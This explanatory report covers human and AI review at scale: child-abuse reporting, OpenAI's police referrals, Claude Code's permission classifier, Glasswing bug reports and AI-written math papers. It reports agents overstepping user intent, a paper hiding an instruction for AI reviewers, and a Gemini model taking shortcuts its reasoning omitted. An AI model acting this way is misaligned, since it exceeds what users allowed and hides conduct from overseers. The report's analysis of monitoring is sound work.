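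Software can't supply information that a company leaves out. More than 10 percent of the companies' reports had too little information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC could not send them to a local police force. NCMEC also labelled over 4.5 million reports "informational", meaning they contained too little information or showed images it had already received many times.

Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Most of this increase doesn't show growth in AI-made abuse, because Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected material in data for training AI. None of Amazon's reports contained information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Reading them all at a minute each would have taken about eleven full-time employees a year, though NCMEC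 could presumably set them aside together because they came from one sender. Amazon's reports had improved by early 2026.

The remaining 400,000 or so reports are harder to dismiss. In more than 182,000, offenders had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 200,000 mentioned AI without explaining how anyone had used it. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos, while companies labelled just over 11,000 as such. Without a label, investigators may search for a child who does not exist. But they can't ignore AI-generated images, because some are altered pictures of real children, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims.

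About 1.9 million reports in 2025 could be traced to a particular US state. If police spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 185 full-time employees just to open them. If one in ten then deserved 20 hours of investigation, they would need about 2,200 more. These times are assumptions, but they show why better software at the companies can overload the police. The companies can double the number of reports in a few months, but police forces have to recruit and train more investigators to handle them.

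Reports of child sex trafficking grew by 323 percent in 2025, largely because a 2024 law required companies to report it, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the crime became more common. NCMEC thinks the new figures give a more realistic picture of the problem, which is a benefit of wider reporting. But its annual figures do not show how many reports led to an arrest or a rescue, so it is hard to tell how much the extra reports helped.

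### How OpenAI reviews conversations

OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its slower process for threats of violence, which involves more human judgement.

OpenAI's software searches conversations using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, hashes and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. When it flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier activity. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find that the user has broken the rules. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and banned users can appeal.

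In a small number of cases, staff investigate in more detail and assess the risk against set criteria, sometimes with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

Reading the surrounding conversation makes sense because one message rarely shows whether its writer is dangerous. A request for ways to kill a man could come from a novelist. Seeing Hasan's earlier emails next to each new one would have helped the San Diego reviewers. But OpenAI has not said how often its software misses a threat. It also has not said how many flags a reviewer handles in a day, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff have time to read conversations as carefully as the process requires.

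### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's process was already broadly similar in 2025, when Gizmodo reported that the company sent flagged threats to human reviewers, who could report imminent ones to the police. That June, the company banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, but did not tell the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on anonymous sources, reports that she had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

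In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that software had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. OpenAI contacted the police after Van Rootselaar killed eight people on February 10, 2026. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. If she opened it after the ban, the ban had only moved her conversations to an account OpenAI was not watching.

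A lower alert threshold would not have changed employees' decision about the first account, but it might have helped with the second, depending on what she wrote there.

A report to the police might not have prevented the attack. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and they might have responded to a report about violent chats with one more visit. But they could have considered the chats together with what they knew about the household, which OpenAI's staff could not. In Hasan's case, too, separate organisations held different parts of the evidence.

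O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its rules with expert help "several months ago" so that its staff could report someone who had not discussed a target, a method and a time. Under the new rules, she said, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI changed the rules before February 10, it could have reviewed old bans under the new criteria. OpenAI presumably bans far fewer people over violence than it flags conversations, so this might have been feasible.

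OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September the province sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

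### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many reports led to an arrest. It has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported at most about one in a million that quarter. The reports still outnumbered the 146 government requests for users' content that it received in the first half of the year.

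An earlier report, IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relays a USA Today story about a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Deputies visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation. The conversations led police to someone who needed protection, and her screenshots supported what they had read.

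The other case is less clear. A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on messages in which he had allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's messages. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge a message in context, and police need that context just as much, particularly if the user was writing fiction or responding to a suggestion from the chatbot.

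Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to news reports about the Brazilian case and a Florida cyberstalking case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. Two cases the company chose can't show how often its other reports were right, or how many dangerous users it missed. A better test would start with people known to have planned attacks. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* describes a British public inquiry that heard about more than 30 cases in which people had used AI to help plan mass-casualty attacks. If the developers disclosed which of those users they had flagged beforehand, outsiders could roughly estimate what share of dangerous users they catch.

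At the same inquiry in November 2026, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, defended the Tumbler Ridge decision under the old threshold but said the referral process had improved. The process may well have improved, but an increase in reports isn't enough to show that, because a company can always make more reports by accepting more mistaken ones.

### The privacy case against wider reporting

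After the attack, OpenAI explained its caution about reporting users to police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports the company's view that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that such reports raise privacy concerns. A visit from armed officers could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a duty to report what people write in private would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. A low threshold for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations. Geist also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, because the same reasoning applies to companies that carry emails and text messages or store documents. Laws about what a chatbot may tell users do not require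 anyone to monitor what users write.

A rough calculation gives his argument some support. If a company with 300 million users reported one in 10,000 of them to the police each year, it would report 30,000 people. Even if one in a hundred of those were planning an attack, 29,700 would not be. Other users would learn of the reports and stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it might have persuaded to seek help. Wartime soldiers wrote more guardedly because they expected a censor to read their letters, and people who confide in a chatbot have much more private things to hold back.

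But a company can report more of what its staff have already read without reading more conversations. OpenAI's employees had read Van Rootselaar's messages and found them alarming enough to debate, so reporting her would have required no extra surveillance. Geist's objection is therefore strongest against a general duty to monitor users or a much lower threshold, and weaker against reporting a few accounts that trained staff have examined and still find frightening. He accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban alone, but he thinks people should judge the company by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

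That requires outsiders to know what the process was. Geist wants the law to require companies to publish their criteria for reporting users and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months but has not committed to including the number of reports by country. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover only the second half of 2026, more than a year after its staff decided not to call the police.

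## Can people check what AI systems write and do?

OpenAI's reviewers read what people write to a chatbot, but someone also has to check what AI systems produce. An agent, an AI system that takes many actions of its own to carry out a task, can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day.

Like censors, people who check AI output must look for rare problems in a large volume of material, and they get tired. But they can also do things censors could not, such as run a program to see what it does, reproduce a software flaw on a test machine, or have a computer check a proof. Developers can also retrain or restrict a model that keeps making the same mistake. Still, reviewers may not understand the output. A mathematician who cannot follow a proof is like a censor faced with a soldier's letter in Polish, and may have no one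 to explain it.

### One dangerous command among dozens

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. A few months later the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

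A high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 percent of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. An AI classifier that Anthropic had built to replace such permission requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

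The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a typical tester to the classifier would have raised recall from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. This may underestimate the testers, who would probably have been more careful if each had seen only a few requests.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The most obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, though part of the drop could arise because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

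Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because users dislike interruptions. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and a developer whose company's database is at stake might check more carefully. Even so, developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to bring 13.6 percent anywhere near 89 percent.

Many users had stopped reviewing each action. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users did so in over 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*.

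### A model as first reader

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which AI models take over most approvals from the user. The agent can read files without approval, and it can also edit files inside the project because the user can inspect and undo those changes later. A classifier, itself a Claude model, checks the remaining actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

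The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reasons through the same action before deciding again. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
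| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the quick decision alone would block nine of them and about 850 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of the blocked actions would be dangerous. With both steps, the classifier would block eight dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, raising that share to about 17 percent. Missing one more dangerous action in ten is a serious drawback, but few users would tolerate 850 needless interruptions.

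The miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic warns that people who carefully approve every action may be worse off if they switch to the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The San Diego reviewers had similar difficulty with the context of Hasan's messages.

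To keep the agent from arguing its way past the check, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent reads, which might contain instructions meant to mislead AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper that told any AI reviewer to give it a good review, in an instruction hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Leaving out this material also improved the classifier's results on the overstepping actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge.

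A classifier, unlike a tired reader, can be corrected and tested again. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested this one on invented examples of dangerous behaviour and gave Anthropic some of those it missed. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Its miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent across all the examples, including a set that Anthropic never saw. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

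Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves and in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

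In Claude Code's auto mode, people still review some actions, but far fewer. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

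### Nineteen false alarms at curl

Edits inside a project skip the classifier on the assumption that someone can check them later. On shared software, that check usually happens when a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before accepting. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of programmer who adopts the feature, but their colleagues have more to review either way. If a team can review 100 changes a week and used to get 95, a 25 percent increase gives it about 119, and its backlog grows by about 19 a week.

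Automated tests can do part of the reviewing, and a failed test is good evidence of a defect. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and they can't show whether a change was a good idea. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each review himself when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him.

The load on reviewers is easiest to measure for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search important software for security flaws. Part of the work covers open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Its maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, are often volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

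| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws it has not had the capacity to report. In the eight weeks before November 2, the number of candidates grew by 11,813, or about 215 a day. If checking one takes two hours, which is only a guess, keeping up would require 54 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

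The number of fixes is in dispute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. The higher figure better measures how many flaws maintainers have dealt with. By that count, they had fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws, although many reports were recent and maintainers had little time to act on them.

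VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the project has shifted the work of checking onto maintainers. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells competing information about software flaws, but the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports its argument. In May 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed flaws and confirmed only one, of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had made public, his project had rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on nine.

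About a quarter of the reports that curl's maintainers had assessed described real flaws, whereas the outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the reports they reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the firms counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it, and VulnCheck links the curl reports to a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl is also only one of 680 projects that have received reports. But its maintainers had to check the reports before they knew which were worth reading.

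Better severity labels would help maintainers decide which reports to read first. According to a VulnCheck analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A label that marks nine in ten reports as urgent is almost useless for triage. In October, the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly. This saves its maintainers from handling minor reports in secret and lets other programmers help.

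Maintainers were already short of time in May, when some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Organisations with more staff coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version checked with an older Claude model. AI-written reports can evidently be useful to a team with enough people to act on them.

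Cornelißen's project suggests that more checking before a report goes out can also help. The project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one again and sent every maintainer a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws. They can assess a demonstration they can run much more quickly than a written argument that a flaw exists. However, the project is small, the figures are Cornelißen's, and Anthropic could not easily check 38,000 candidates the same way.

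### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published the results on October 6, 2026, in 722 manuscripts, which formed 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

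The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error, such as writing a minus for a plus, had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Within about a day, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. There are probably more errors, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts closely in that time.

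Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Such proofs cover about 42 percent of the main results, according to the repository, or about 45 percent of the papers, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. Readers no longer have to check these results for sign errors or missing steps, but someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the paper's claim, because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

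Computer checking, like the printed sentences on a field postcard, leaves very little for a person to interpret. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier set of OpenAI results, for which a reader would need to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Reading a formal statement takes some skill, and the definitions behind it may be long, but a specialist could probably get through twelve in a few days.

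People have to read the other manuscripts to check them. If 55 percent lack a computer-checked proof, there are about 400 of them. At 40 hours each, reading them all would take about 16,000 hours, or a year's work for nine full-time employees. The world's mathematicians could easily spare that much time in total, but only a few people may be able to follow any one of these proofs, and they have other work. When a model from the same company, OpenAI, solved a famous geometry problem in May, the company privately sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. Arranging that kind of review for 400 manuscripts would be hard.

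Specialists who looked at the October manuscripts had trouble even deciding which to read. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts connected with number theory, his field, and found seven relevant. Only one had a computer-checked proof. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

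The writing was uneven. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof can be correct and still teach its readers nothing. Mathematicians need to understand a method before they can use it elsewhere, and computer checking doesn't help them understand it.

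Human reviewers also miss errors that take no expertise to spot. Retraction Watch reports that an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute or so, but few reviewers are likely to look up all of them. The auditors used AI to check the references. Software is well suited to this task because there is a definite answer and a person can quickly confirm each suspected fake.

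### What European law expects of an overseer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The testers who approved dangerous commands may have shown it, or they may just have got used to clicking. The remedy depends on which it was, because fewer approval requests should help people who click out of habit but won't help someone who reads a bad recommendation carefully and trusts it.

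Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

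Employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't cover most programming agents.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

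A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives reason to doubt that people who can overrule an AI system will use that power well. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices. In discussions afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

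Even an overseer free of automation bias has little chance of noticing discrimination from one rejected applicant, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. Comparing a thousand of the system's recommendations for men and women would be a better test than asking a thousand people whether each recommendation looks reasonable.

Article 14 allows that kind of testing, since it requires overseers to be able to monitor how the system operates. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could give its staff the training, the warnings and the stop button and still not know whether they catch half the system's mistakes or one in ten. It could find out by planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

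### When the reasoning leaves out the shortcut

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs that a model is cheating on a task or pursuing something its user did not ask for. Google uses AI to monitor both the reasoning and the actions of its models, and a dedicated team follows up on the alerts. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

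The technique depends on the model writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought that the training was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

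This limits the share of shortcuts that reviewers can catch. Before the penalty, a reader who recognised every mention of a shortcut could have caught about 89 percent of the shortcuts. Afterwards, the same reader could have caught only about 64 percent. More staff or a better monitor would not have helped, because the text did not mention the rest.

Training favoured reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, which the model could produce either by not taking them or by taking them and leaving them out. It may therefore not have been hiding anything, unlike a soldier writing with the censor in mind.

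Unlike a censor, an AI developer can change the system that produces the text under review, but doing so can damage the reviewer's evidence. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds something bad in its reasoning, they may get cleaner reasoning without any change in behaviour. Google therefore avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal and encourages other developers to keep their models' reasoning useful for monitoring.

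A reviewer can check a model's actions, as Claude Code's classifier does, or test the result instead of relying on the model's reasoning. A program that passes its tests only because the model copied the expected answers into it will fail on new inputs, whatever the model wrote about it. Anthropic treats monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, since checking actions can catch a model that conceals its reasons, while the reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind a command that looks harmless.

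## How can a small amount of human review be used best?

An institution that can read only one message in a hundred can choose messages at random, by risk or by sender, and can read them before or after delivery. It can also spend some of its review time checking the reviewers' decisions.

### What 300 clean messages show

Suppose a manager draws 300 messages at random from a million and finds no violations. If 1 percent of the million were violations, the chance of drawing 300 clean messages would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The manager can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows for up to about 10,000 violations.

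*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for this calculation, because some were claiming to have had no complications. After n operations without a complication, where n is more than 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, which at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If reviewers find no problems in 20 messages, the upper limit on the rate of problem messages is still 14 percent, so a sample that small shows very little.

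Both formulas assume that the reader recognises every violation. If the reader recognises only 80 percent of them, 300 apparently clean messages leave a limit of about 1.2 percent.

Random sampling is much worse at finding rare messages. Suppose 20 of the million messages matter, and staff never misjudge a message they read. If they read a random share f, the chance that they draw none of the 20 is (1 − f)^20. To get this down to 5 percent, they have to read about 14 percent of the collection, or 139,000 messages, which would take one person 16 months of full-time work at 60 an hour. On average, they would find fewer than three of the 20. For a 95 percent chance of finding all 20, they would have to read 99.7 percent of the collection.

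A random sample measures common problems well but is nearly useless for catching rare ones. If 5 percent of a firm's emails break a rule, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 violations, even if nobody knew beforehand what to look for.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

A firm that has some idea where the violations are can do better. For example, a brokerage firm might have 100,000 emails a month, of which software flags 2,000. The firm doesn't know it, but 200 of the flagged emails (one in ten) and 490 of the others (one in 200) are violations. Staff have 25 hours, enough to read 1,500 emails, and we assume they recognise every violation.

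| Emails read | Violations found | What the firm learns about unflagged emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 at random from all emails | about 10 | A fair estimate of the violation rate |
| 1,500 flagged | about 150 | Nothing |
| 1,000 flagged and 500 unflagged | about 103 | A rough estimate of the violation rate |

Reviewers find the most violations by reading only flagged emails, but the firm would then never discover that its software misses most violations. If reviewers spend a third of their time on unflagged emails, they find about 47 fewer violations a month, but the firm can discover this problem.

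The firm has to weight the violations it finds in the mixed sample. Suppose staff find 100 violations among the flagged emails and three among the unflagged ones. They read half of the flagged emails and one in 196 of the unflagged ones, so each flagged violation counts as two and each unflagged violation counts as 196. The estimated total is 200 + 588, or 788, and the software's estimated recall is 200/788, or 25 percent. Without the weights, the firm would conclude from 103 violations in 1,500 emails that 7 percent of all emails are violations, about nine times the weighted estimate.

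Three violations are too few for a precise estimate. The unflagged emails could plausibly contain from about 120 to 1,700 violations, which puts the software's recall between 10 and 62 percent. If staff repeat the exercise for six months and find 15 violations in 3,000 unflagged emails, the range for recall narrows to about 20 to 42 percent, provided that the software and the emails haven't changed much. The firm could then justify a lower alert threshold or better software.

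If only 20 in a million messages are important, even a sample of 3,000 unflagged messages will almost certainly contain none, so the institution has to find another way to test its review.

### Guns that are not in the bag

An organization can plant messages that ought to be flagged and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way every day. Many have software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Screeners learn whether they caught each projected image. At many European airports, those who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

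The fake weapons are partly meant to counter the tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who seldom see a target look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there.

Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88 percent of the planted items. But when 51 of its screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent of the images of bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds looked realistic, but they warn that screeners could learn to look for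 the flaws instead of the weapons.

The 88 percent may therefore overstate real performance. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed over 70 percent of mock weapons and explosives. The airports and items were presumably different, so unrealistic images can't explain the whole gap. Still, an institution should be careful about assuming that its reviewers catch real items as often as planted ones.

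Planting test messages adds little to a reviewer's reading. If one message in every hundred is a test, a reviewer who reads 480 messages a day will see 50 tests in about two weeks. A reviewer who catches 44 of the 50 probably has a true catch rate between 76 and 95 percent. That range is narrow enough for 50 tests to identify someone who is barely reading.

Tests at that rate are unlikely to make reviewers much more alert, because the tests are still rarer than the targets that laboratory volunteers often miss. Someone also has to write convincing tests, vary their subjects and withdraw them before an investigator opens a case.

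### Two readers or twice as many messages?

In English breast screening, two experts independently examine every woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed data on 1.07 million women, in whom screening found 8,761 cancers. Another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, so screening found 81 percent of the total. Some of the 2,046 may have developed after the screening. The figures don't show how many of the 8,761 a single expert would have missed.

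If two readers each catch 80 percent of important messages and their errors are independent, together they will catch 96 percent. The second reader doubles the reading time and nearly doubles the number of false flags. The benefit can also be much smaller. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a typical human tester would have added almost nothing to the AI classifier.

Most institutions have unread messages that a second reader could read instead of rereading ones already reviewed. With a million messages and staff time for 200,000 readings, reviewers would catch 16 percent of the important messages by reading 200,000 random messages once, but only 9.6 percent by reading 100,000 twice.

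Rereading messages finds more important ones than reading the same number of new messages only if those already read were more than five times as likely to be important. On average, a first reader catches 80 percent of the important messages in a pile. A second reader catches 80 percent of the 20 percent that the first missed, which is 16 percent of the total. In the brokerage example, the flagged emails are 20 times as likely to be important as the rest, so once staff have read all 2,000, they should read them again before turning to the others, while still keeping some time for the unflagged sample.

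Having a second person review a small batch of messages can also help estimate how many violations both reviewers miss. Suppose Ann finds 40 violations in a batch and Ben finds 35, including 28 of Ann's 40. This suggests that Ben catches about 70 percent of violations. If his 35 are 70 percent of the total, there are about 50. Together they found 47, so they missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because messages that are hard for Ann are usually hard for Ben too. The method also works only if Ben can't see Ann's verdicts.

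### Breaks don't seem to improve detection

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested this limit in a 60-minute simulation. One group took ten-minute breaks after 20 minutes of screening, and the other took none. Performance did not fall in either group, although the breaks made the work less distressing.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues followed this with a four-month field study at an airport (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). One group screened for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could choose when to stop, up to an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the two groups detected the same share of planted threats.

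The mammogram data also support this. The 360 experts did not find fewer cancers as a session went on, even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 by the end, and raised fewer false alarms. They called back 4.7 percent of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2 percent by the 200th woman. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference comes to 28,400 unnecessary call-backs. After a break, the call-back rate went partly back up.

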